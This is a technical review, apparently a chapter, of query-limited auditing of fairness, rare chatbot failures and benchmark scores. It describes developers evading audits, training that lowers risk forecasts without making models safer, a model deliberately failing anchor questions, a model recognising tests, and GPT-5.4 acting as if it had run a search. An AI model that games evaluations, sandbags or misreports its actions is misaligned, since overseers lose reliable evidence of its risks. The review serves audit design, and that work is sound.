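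In this example, however, the auditor can't limit the gap to 80 points, because that calculation assumes everyone knows which group the lender will favour. The groups start level, so the lender can wait to see the questions and then widen the gap in the less protected direction. The auditor's best defence is to guard 50 decisions in each direction, which leaves 450 reversals and a gap of 90 points. That is half of the 1.8 range, because the lender can move equally far either way.

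Verma and colleagues also consider an auditor who wants the audit set to represent the model fairly, and so can't concentrate on the decisions most open to abuse. If the set has equal numbers from each group and the gap within it must be within 5 points of the true gap, their bound for the same lender rises from 80 points to 89.5, even when everyone knows the direction.

In experiments on the student data, choosing people near the model's decision boundary protected better than choosing at random, especially for neural networks. To choose this way, the auditor needs to know where the boundary is or how confident the model is about each person, and a developer that returns only yes or no provides neither.

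### What a developer who needs a useful model can do

A lender who widened the gap to 80 points would have to reverse 400 of its 1,000 decisions. If the original decisions were good, 40% of the new ones would be bad. With two equal groups, a lender willing to get 1% of its decisions wrong can move the gap by only two points. The worst cases therefore greatly overstate the danger from a lender whose audited model was already the most profitable available.

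The experiments with 500 settings partly support this. When the researchers chose settings in the usual way, by accuracy on data held back from training, the ranges were close to zero on the two larger datasets. Results on the student data were more mixed.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* nevertheless concludes that developers can evade audits while losing little accuracy. For each type of model, the researchers compared the most accurate setting with the one that left the widest range. Choosing the setting that was harder to audit reduced accuracy by less than 1%, except for trees and linear models on the student data. But this comparison uses the most accurate model available under each setting, which need not be unfair, so the figure measures only the accuracy lost by declaring a flexible family before the audit. A developer who then used that flexibility to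 introduce a huge gap would probably lose much more accuracy.

The argument from usefulness fails when the audited model was a compromise. Suppose the lender's most profitable rule has a gap of 15 points, and the lender reverses 55 decisions to bring the gap down to 4 for the audit. With 500 people in each group, 100 random queries will include about five or six of those decisions. The lender must keep these as they were in the audit, but it can change the rest back afterwards, which returns the gap to almost 14 points and makes the model more profitable. To do this, it needs a model flexible enough to make exceptions for the few people the auditor asked about. A large tree may be flexible enough, but a small linear model usually isn't.

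The auditor should therefore ask why the developer chose its family, and be suspicious of a flexible model that is no more accurate than a simple one. The auditor also needs a way to confirm that the developer really used the declared family, which can't be done from the model's answers alone. The same paper recommends giving regulators more than query access, or requiring certificates that let them verify a model's fairness efficiently.

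### Measuring the gap without rebuilding the model

An auditor who knows the family could learn a close copy of the model and measure the copy's gap. But the copy has to be very accurate when one group is small. If the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants, a copy that matches the model on 99% of all applicants can still be wrong about 10% of that group, and the estimated gap can be off by 10 points.

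Ajarra and colleagues use Fourier analysis to avoid learning the whole model. They code each yes-or-no feature as +1 or −1 and write the model as a weighted sum of products of features. For example, a lender that approves people who have exactly one of two features follows the rule −x₁x₂, where +1 means approval. This rule uses only one of the four possible terms for two features. With 20 features there are over a million possible terms, so the auditor chooses queries that reveal the terms with large weights and ignores the rest.

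The estimate depends on the ignored terms having a small sum, not on an assumed family of models. Some protection against later changes has been proved, but only for changes to a limited set of weights, and a developer has no reason to change only those weights.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose that the auditor submit one person from each group and the developer reveal only the difference between the two decisions, which is 1, 0 or −1. The average difference over random pairs is the demographic parity gap, however the auditor matches the people. The auditor assumes a family of possible comparison rules, which the paper calls bias probes, and asks only about pairs on which the remaining rules disagree.

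The number of questions depends on a new measure of the family's complexity. This measure is the largest number of pairs such that, for each pair, some rule differs from a common reference rule on that pair alone. If it is large, the auditor may have to check many pairs one by one. Yan and Zhang left open how disagreement between models determines the number of questions a fairness audit needs, and Ajarra and Basu present the measure as an answer.

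The paired format only partly protects the developer's secrets. An answer of 0 doesn't reveal whether both people got loans or neither did, but an answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions. The paper proves that it is computationally hard to find a small set of pairs that would identify the model, but an auditor could still learn a great deal about the model from a larger set.

Ajarra and Basu also give a version for developers who falsify answers. The auditor replaces each question with several about similar pairs and takes the most common answer. Suppose the developer falsifies each answer with 20% probability, and a similar pair has a 10% chance of having a different true answer. An audit that would have taken 1,000 questions then takes 110,000.

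The guarantee requires that the chance of a false answer stay below one half for every question, whatever the developer has seen so far. A developer who deliberately falsifies two particular answers out of 400 breaks this condition, because the chance of a false answer to those two questions is 100%. The method is therefore better suited to random interference than to a developer who knows which answers matter.

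## Estimate rare failures by extrapolation

Large chatbots don't belong to any family as narrow as the lender's cutoffs. Finding a failure that occurs once in a million prompts takes about three million random tests at 95% confidence. An auditor could avoid most of those tests by studying near-failures, but this requires assuming that the riskiest prompts in use continue the pattern of the riskiest prompts in the test.

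### Fit a line to the nearest misses

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and a dangerous answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of the unwanted answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p. A prompt with a p of one in 10,000 will probably pass any ordinary test, but it is 100,000 times as likely to produce the unwanted answer as a prompt with a p of one in a billion.

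The auditor estimates p for every test prompt and converts it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which is higher for riskier prompts. The auditor then ranks the scores. The highest of 1,000 scores marks the level that about one prompt in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest marks the level that about one in 100 reaches. Writing S for the share of prompts that score above ψ, the auditor fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

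ln S = aψ + b.

To forecast the risk of the worst prompt in a million uses, the auditor sets S to one in a million, solves for ψ and converts the result back to p.

Suppose the tenth-highest score corresponds to a p of one in a million, the highest to one in 10,000, and the other eight lie on the line between them. Each tenfold increase in rarity then multiplies the exponent of p by two-thirds, from −6 to −4, then to about −2.67.

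| How rare the prompt is | Chance that it elicits the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The auditor can forecast that the worst prompt in a million will produce a dangerous answer about once in 15 tries, even if the auditor has never seen one.

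The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln S is almost linear at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution by analogy with the steady improvement of language models with more training. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't prove that one will fit.

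The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 others would be. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 uses, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts outside that range must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

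An outside auditor might find the first step the hardest, because asking a question 100 times can't measure a probability of one in a million. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the chance of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. Many developers don't reveal these probabilities, and an auditor who gets them from the developer has to trust that they are accurate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt. Their forecasts of whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. But an auditor who samples 100 answers for each of 1,000 prompts is back to 100,000 queries.

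### Kinds of input that the test misses

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out two conditions for an accurate forecast. The tail must be log-linear, meaning that the line stays straight up to the number of uses the auditor cares about, and the test set must contain the kinds of input that fail worst.

Random sampling can miss a rare kind of prompt that often causes failures. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 is of an unusual kind, such as a request in a rare dialect, and half of the answers to such prompts are dangerous. A random test set of 1,000 prompts has about a 95% chance of containing none of them, in which case its ten highest scores contain no sign of the problem. But a million uses will include about 50 such prompts and produce about 25 dangerous answers. An auditor who extrapolated from those ten scores and forecast that even the worst prompt would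 produce a dangerous answer only once in 15 tries would be badly wrong, although the fitted line may describe every other kind of prompt perfectly.

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when a model's users ask different things from its testers. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as their tests.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of a forecast, meaning the forecast score minus the highest score in use, into

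noise + curvature − missing inputs,

plus a remainder that is small for some tails but not for others. The noise comes from the luck of the draw, and apart from its scale it has the same distribution for every model. With ten scores it makes forecasts too high on average. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale its average rarity is about one in 1,780. For the tenth highest, the method's one in 100 is nearly right. The real scores therefore cover a wider range of rarity than the method assumes, and the fitted line climbs too fast.

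Curvature makes the forecast too low if scores rise faster than the line as prompts get rarer, and too high if they level off. Missing inputs can only make it too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, using eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and 44 test prompts at a time. For every model, the forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes they tried. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

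A test set of 44 prompts is very small, but a larger one doesn't reliably fix the problem. For a similar set of prompts and the smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast for ten times as many uses as test prompts was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Forecasts of some other quantities, such as the length of replies, were usually too high, probably because those quantities have a maximum that the extrapolated line exceeds. An auditor therefore can't make the method safe by adding a fixed margin.

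### When the developer trains the model to fit the line

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so the developer can change it. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing it deliberately to make forecasts more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. Their main method allows only adjustments that push a score towards lower risk.

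In one experiment, a chatbot had to keep a password secret. The researchers included a few specially optimised attacks, rare enough that most test sets of 44 prompts had none but most deployments of 891 prompts had at least one. The new training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell almost eightfold. Training the chatbot only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In another experiment, an agent had to cross a grid with occasional traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for higher reward did just as well, with a factor of 15. When the researchers also applied a statistical correction to both forecasts, the new method did better, with a factor of 52 compared with 26.

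An honest developer could use such training to make small audits more informative. The gains also appeared with five other forecasting methods that the training hadn't used. In a harder version of the password game, the untrained model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies and the trained model in none. But the developer needs examples of the rare kinds of input to train on, and the new passwords and grids that the researchers tested were all of the kinds used in training.

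A predictable model isn't necessarily safe. In an earlier version of the password experiment, when the researchers removed the restriction on raising risk, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. An auditor using that model's forecast would at least have been warned. A model with a low forecast and a high true risk would be more dangerous. None of these experiments tried to produce one, but it seems possible because the forecast depends only on the ten highest test scores. Training that makes a model safer only on the kinds of prompt that testers commonly use would lower the forecast and could leave rarer kinds as risky as before. A developer might train a model this way without meaning to deceive anyone.

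Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Their own first runs on the toxic prompts show that a score can improve while the model gets worse. All twelve runs improved the forecast, but the models they checked gave no usable answer to any of 16 ordinary prompts and mostly produced asterisks. A gentler version of the training reduced the forecast's squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, and its models still answered normally.

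An auditor who learns that a developer trained against the forecaster should therefore give a reassuring forecast less weight as independent evidence. The auditor can give it somewhat more weight if it also holds for risk scores and kinds of prompt that the developer didn't use in training. Because the auditor has to know about the training to make these adjustments, the terms of the audit should address its disclosure.

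### Make failures common, then correct for it

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by producing real failures. The auditor samples from an altered source in which failures are more common. To correct for this, the auditor counts each failure x as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, where P(x) is its probability under the original source and Q(x) is its probability under the altered one.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 to a certain prompt is dangerous, and an altered version of the model gives each dangerous answer 1,000 times as often. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model will be dangerous. To correct for the higher rate, the auditor counts each one as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. An auditor who took 500 samples from the original model would probably see no dangerous answers.

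The correction works well only if the altered model produces every important kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the problem under-coverage when it doesn't. Suppose the dangerous answers come in two equally common kinds, and the altered model gives the first kind 1,000 times as often and the second 1,000 times less often. Almost every audit of 500 samples will report a rate near one in 20,000, half the true figure. About one audit in 40,000 will include an answer of the second kind, which counts as 1,000 failures and produces an estimated failure rate of 200%. These rare overestimates make the average over all possible audits correct, but an auditor who runs only one will almost certainly get the low estimate.

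*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used importance sampling to search for inputs that cause a rare output. It tested very small language models on outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With about 65,000 model runs per estimate, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the models' internal activity, and both beat ordinary sampling. However, importance sampling has to find failing inputs, so it would not help against the cryptographic triggers in Srivastava's proof.

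A developer can also train against this kind of estimate. Wu and Hilton point out that this amounts to adversarial training, in which the developer finds inputs that cause failures and trains the model on them. To lower the estimate, the developer therefore has to work on failures the search found. This probably makes the estimate harder to improve cosmetically than a fitted line, though failures the search misses can remain.

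For a chatbot, the auditor can also keep the prompt fixed and study the chatbot's possible answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They matched the estimates from this kind of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from altered models.

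They also found that harmless-looking wording changes could shift a request's risk by orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is weak evidence of a model's risk in use. To cover untested prompts, they used their estimates in a forecast based on extreme value theory. That forecast again depends on the shape of the tail and the choice of test prompts.

The auditor needs deep access for this, because someone has to alter the model and compare the altered model's word probabilities with the original's. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift their effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. Schwarzer and Niekum object to methods of this kind on more basic grounds, because deliberately causing many severe failures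 may be dangerous even in a test.

### Approach the failure in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure from a model's answers alone, by splitting the failure into a series of more common events. The auditor sends a random batch of prompts, selects the 10% with the most severe results, and creates variations on them, accepting only those at least as severe as the cut-off for that 10%. The auditor then repeats the process with the new batch. If 10% of the batch crosses the failure threshold after three rounds of selection, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With 100 prompts per batch, that takes about 400 answers. The later prompts are variations on a few selected ones, though, so they carry less information than independent samples would.

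The researchers measured excessively long answers in twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and repetitive answers in the ten that were openly available. In some cases they needed only 200 evaluations. Both behaviours come in degrees, so near-misses can guide the search. The search would have no such guidance if a failure appeared suddenly, without near-misses.

The probabilities also refer to an artificial set of prompts, which the method builds by turning random numbers into words from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". An auditor can use them to compare two models under the same conditions, but can't use them to tell a regulator how often users will encounter the failure. A developer could probably recognise such odd prompts as a test.

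### Replay real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) takes its prompts from conversations that users had with an earlier model. The researchers remove the last reply from each conversation and have the new model write one instead. Another model checks the new replies for misbehaviour, and the share that fail is the forecast of the new model's failure rate in use. After release, the researchers can repeat the measurement on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

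In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 models. Their simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. It predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, and they think better engineering could remove them.

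Real conversations also make the test harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, but at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations. The model itself is therefore less likely to answer selectively, but a developer who knows which conversations are simulated could still do so.

The simulation still samples at random, so it can easily miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. That would be importance sampling again, which requires knowing where the failures are likely to be.

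Outside auditors rarely have a developer's private conversations, so the researchers also tried 100,000 public ones from WildChat, dating from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor who uses public conversations doesn't have to rely on the developer to choose them, but the developer can download the same conversations and train on them before the audit.

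## Predict a full benchmark score from a few questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Benchmarks?*). Asking them all can be slow and expensive, especially if a model reasons at length before each answer. But earlier models have already answered every question, and an auditor who has their answers can ask a new model a few questions and use those answers to predict how it would do on the rest.

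### Abilities and difficulties

The usual tool is item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β and a discrimination α, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

σ(α·θ − β), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. θ and α can also be lists with one number per skill, and α·θ is then the sum of the products of matching numbers. The auditor fits all these values to the earlier models' answers, then keeps the questions' values fixed and estimates only the new model's ability.

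Suppose every question has α = 1, and a third of the benchmark's questions have a difficulty of −2, a third 0 and a third 2. The auditor asks 100 questions of difficulty 0, and the new model gets 73 right. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the model's ability is about 1. The formula predicts that the model would get 95% of the easy questions and 27% of the hard ones right. The predicted full score is the average of 95, 73 and 27, or 65%.

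A question gives the most information about a model's ability when the model is equally likely to pass or fail it. With α = 1, the information from a question that the model passes with probability p is p(1 − p), so one question with p = 50% gives about as much information as five with p = 95%. The information from many questions can be added up only if the answers correlate through ability alone. *Enough is enough*, a forum post on the returns to longer benchmarks, points out that real answers also correlate in other ways, so each extra question adds less information than the formula predicts. An auditor who relies on the formula will therefore report too narrow a margin of error.

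### Fixed subsets and adaptive tests

Two methods from 2024 choose a short test once and give it to every model. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes both. The first, anchor points, groups questions that the same earlier models tended to get right, then picks the most central question in each group and weights it by the group's size. If a group has 300 questions, the answer to one of them counts for all 300. The second, tinyBenchmarks, can instead group questions by their difficulty and how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones. It combines the weighted score with a prediction from item response theory. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports that tinyBenchmarks used 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions.

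In an adaptive test, each question depends on the answers so far. The test starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, poses the most informative question for that ability, updates the estimate and repeats. This resembles the halving search for the lender's cutoff, except that a single answer makes some abilities less likely without ruling any out. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports that one such test, Fluid Benchmarking, used 102 earlier models to cut the number of MMLU questions fiftyfold.

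All these methods assume that the new model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses resembles that of the models used for fitting. In the example, the auditor asked no hard questions, so the 27% figure comes entirely from how earlier models of similar ability did on them. If the new model would get 60% of the hard questions right, its true score is 76%, and the auditor's prediction is 11 points too low, an error the auditor can't detect from the 100 answers.

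### Small changes to a familiar system

The assumption is safest when the new system is a slightly changed version of the old one. A study by She and Lin looked at a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers repeatedly tested the agent on 519 questions, and a full run took about three hours. The researchers fitted their methods to 287 runs from the first four weeks and tested them on 287 later runs.

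With 200 questions, the best adaptive test missed the full score by an average of 1.03 percentage points, compared with 1.40 for a fixed subset and 1.79 for random samples. Random sampling would have needed about 330 questions to match the adaptive test. With only 50 questions, a simpler adaptive test that gave each run a single ability score had an average error of 6.46 points, compared with 4.41 for random sampling.

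The developers chose the fixed subset anyway because it was easier to run and let them compare versions question by question. It also worked without refitting on five other families of agents, where its average error with 200 questions was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random samples. She and Lin recommend refitting after material changes and periodically running the full benchmark. These developers were measuring their own product, so they had no reason to cheat.

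### Models that are better than earlier ones

Auditors often have to examine a model that is better than its predecessors. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one experiment, they fitted the methods to a random three-quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the others. In another, they fitted the methods to the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

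| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

The regression learns from the earlier models how much weight to give each answer. It predicted scores well for similar models but badly for stronger ones, and asking four times as many questions barely helped. Extra questions reduce the error that comes from which questions happen to be picked, but most of this error came from applying the weaker models' pattern to models that didn't fit it. Only one method beat random sampling on average for the stronger models, and it uses a random sample to correct its predictions.

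Zhang and colleagues also write that random sampling with twice as many questions beats every other method, even on similar models, but their averages don't support this. Random sampling had an average error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, while the best method had an average error of 2.7 points with 50.

Bowyer and colleagues found the same failure in a newer method, which picks questions that are closely related to the full score but not to one another. Using a tenth of the questions on seven benchmarks, the method had a typical error of 1.9 points on similar models and 11.4 on stronger ones, compared with 3.5 and 3.8 for random sampling. It also put about 24% of pairs of stronger models in the wrong order, twice as many as random sampling did. But when the researchers held back a whole family of models, such as Meta's Llama models, the error stayed at 1.9 points. The method may therefore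 still work on a model from an unfamiliar developer if the model's ability is within the range of the earlier models.

Even on similar models, the new method's predictions tended to be too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. In an audit of dangerous abilities, underestimating the strongest models is the worse mistake.

Older benchmarks also have few questions that challenge such models. Zhou and colleagues found that question difficulties rarely exceeded 1, while the best models had abilities well above 3. With α = 1, a model with an ability of 3 answers even a question of difficulty 1 correctly 88% of the time.

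An auditor who tries to predict one benchmark from the results of others has a similar problem. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tests this with BenchPress, the method from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026). It reports a typical error of 6.3 points, but 22 points for ResearchCodeBench and 17 for LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. Both benchmarks measure abilities that the others hardly cover. A new dangerous ability would probably be hard to predict for the same reason.

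### What a published subset gives away

Suppose the auditor publishes 100 anchor questions for MMLU, each representing an equal share of the benchmark. A developer trains a model on them, and it gets ten more right without improving at anything else. The predicted score rises by 10 percentage points, but the score on all 14,042 questions rises by only 10/14,042, or about 0.07 percentage points. On a test of dangerous abilities, a model that deliberately failed ten anchor questions it could have answered would look 10 points less capable than it is.

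A secret random sample of 100 questions is much harder to exploit. To gain 10 points on average, the developer would have to teach the model the answers to about 1,400 questions that it would otherwise get wrong. The developer could do that if the whole benchmark were public. The short test would then predict the full score correctly, but the full score would no longer measure how well the model answers new questions.

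A developer can also benefit from a published subset without training on it. Suppose it has ten versions of a model that would each get half of the full benchmark right, and it submits the one that scores highest on the 100 published questions. If the versions' scores vary independently, the winner's score will be about 7.7 points too high on average. Picking the best of the ten on a test of 14,042 questions would add only about 0.65 points. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so the real gains would be smaller. But a developer that compares versions on the published questions during ordinary development gets some of this boost even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

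### Evidence of tuning to known tests

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect by searching for prompts that would raise the scores of eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. They then tested the shortlisted prompts on a separate set of questions, picked the one with the best score, and reported that score. Depending on the subject and search method, it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference figure, a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts. That gap overstates the effect of reusing the questions, because the winning prompt may really be better than most of the others. When the researchers picked the winner on some of the questions and scored it on others, the reported scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower, which is a better estimate of what reuse added. The researchers did the tuning themselves, so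 the experiment shows how large the effect can be but not how often developers produce it.

There is more direct evidence about one released model. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong answer keys in seven public benchmarks. They flagged a question if stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to agree with its key. They then tested reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers, and found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Greater ability can't easily explain this, because a better model should agree with wrong keys less often.

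The developer may have accidentally included benchmark data among the model's 40 million training examples, which came from public datasets, or it may have tuned the model too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel conclude that it's impossible to tell from the answers alone which explanation is right, so the answers are not evidence of an intent to deceive. But an auditor can give the model's benchmark score less weight without proving intent. The auditor can also use errors in a public benchmark's answer key to check whether other models have learned the key instead of the subject.

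### Replace the questions

An auditor can retire questions once a developer has seen them. If the questions start out secret, a benchmark of 14,042 is enough for 140 tests of 100 questions with no repeats. Even if the auditor reuses questions and draws 100 at random each time, a developer who memorised the last test would on average see fewer than one of its questions in the next.

The auditor loses little accuracy by choosing questions at random instead of selecting them carefully. In the experiments by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, regression on a random subset reduced the error on similar models by an average of 37%, compared with 42% when they searched 10,000 random subsets for the best one. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also finds that random subsets often work well, though the results are unstable. But rotation means earlier models may have answered different questions. *Benchmark Prediction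 with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) gives a method for predicting scores from such records.

To calibrate a large bank of questions, the auditor has to run them on existing models. If the auditor uses developers' own services, the developers can record the questions. The auditor could instead run openly available models on its own computers, but these are usually weaker than the newest models, and predictions fail when the models used for calibration are weaker than the one being audited.

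Even with a large question bank, a developer who has the questions and their fitted values can predict most of an adaptive test, just as the lender could predict the halving search. The auditor can make this harder by choosing at random among the more informative questions, but this makes the test somewhat less accurate. The developer can also learn from the fitted values which answers the auditor expects, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a developer can exploit such knowledge.

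Wang and colleagues generate new questions when the existing bank is unsuitable. They calibrated banks for four kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests and resisting pressure to agree with a user's false claims. Their scale comes from nine reference models, which they assume cover the range of abilities of the models under test. If a new model falls outside that range, a search program creates questions until it finds some that the model passes about half the time. The reference models then answer these questions, which places the questions on the existing scale. At 40 attempts per model, each question requires 360 answers, none of which have to come from the audited model.

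A developer can't train on questions that don't exist yet, but calibration becomes unreliable if the new model is far stronger than the reference models. Suppose the best reference model has an ability of 2 and the new model has an ability of 6. A question that the new model passes half the time has a difficulty of 6, and the best reference model passes it with probability σ(−4), or 1.8%. In 40 attempts, the reference model will probably pass at most once, so the auditor can hardly distinguish this question from a much harder one. The auditor needs stronger reference models, which may not exist if the new model is the best so far.

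## Check the assumption with a random sample

A model-assisted audit corrects the rule's predictions with a random sample. It is a compromise between the ten-question audit, which was 15 points off because the lender didn't really use a cutoff, and random sampling alone, which takes about 7,000 queries by the cautious calculation. A few hundred queries may be enough if the assumption is true. If it is false, the auditor finds out and needs more queries to reach a sound verdict.

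### The difference estimator

Suppose the auditor has a list of applicants and a prediction f for each of them, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Y is the lender's actual decision. The auditor queries m applicants at random and estimates the approval rate as

(average of f over the whole list) + (average of Y − f over the m applicants).

On average, the second term cancels any bias in the predictions. The auditor has to finalize the predictions before drawing the sample, because predictions fitted to the sampled answers would look more accurate than they are.

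The variance of the estimate is Var(Y − f)/m. The table shows what this means for 400 queries in a group where the lender approves half of the applicants.

| Predictions | Var(Y − f) | Standard error | 95% margin (points) | Queries needed without predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.025 | ±4.9 | 400 |
| Right for 95% of applicants | 0.05 | 0.011 | ±2.2 | 2,000 |
| No better than a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.035 | ±6.9 | 200 |

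Coin-toss predictions double the variance because they add their own randomness to that of the decisions. The interval widens, but it still contains the true rate about 95% of the time.

### The lender's audit in 306 queries

After ten questions, the auditor believes that the lender approves everyone who scores 600 or more. The auditor then draws 148 people at random from each group and compares the lender's decisions with this rule. Suppose the rule matches every decision. If it were wrong for more than 2.5% of a group, the chance of seeing no disagreement among 148 people from that group would be less than 2.5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rule is wrong for at most 2.5% of each group, so the estimate of the gap is off by at most five points. The whole audit takes 306 queries, compared with 7,012 for random sampling alone.

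The 148 is ln(40)/0.025, rounded up. This is the formula for the sample size needed to see a rare failure at least once, where a failure is a disagreement. The auditor can't use the standard error here because if no predictions in the sample are wrong, the estimated variance is zero and so is the margin of error.

Both totals come from the cautious method, which splits the error and the risk between the groups. If the auditor calculates the risk for the gap directly, 60 people per group are enough, and the totals are 130 and 2,952.

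The rule saves more queries when the auditor wants more precision, because the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For an error of one point, the cautious method takes 1,486 queries with the rule and about 175,000 without it.

### When the lender disagrees with the rule

The audit is still useful if the sample turns up a single disagreement. The auditor can be 97.5% confident that the rule is wrong for at most 3.7% of the group where it occurred, and the bound on the gap's error rises from 5 points to about 6.2. To allow for one disagreement in each group without loosening the bound, the auditor can plan to sample 221 people per group instead of 148.

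If the lender also refuses everyone from 650 to 740, the sample will contain about 15 disagreements in group 1 and 37 in group 0. The difference estimator then moves the estimated gap from 5 points to about 20, the true figure. The margin is about ±8.5 points. To reduce it to ±5, the auditor would need about 427 people per group, compared with 707 without any predictions. Even the wrong rule reduces the number of queries needed, because it still predicts most decisions correctly.

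The auditor will also notice that all the disagreements lie between 650 and 740, and can add a band of refusals to the rule. Testing the new rule takes a new random sample, because the auditor used the old disagreements to write it. Each new check adds a risk of a wrong verdict, so an auditor who may need two checks should allow a 2.5% risk for each.

### Predictions from machine learning

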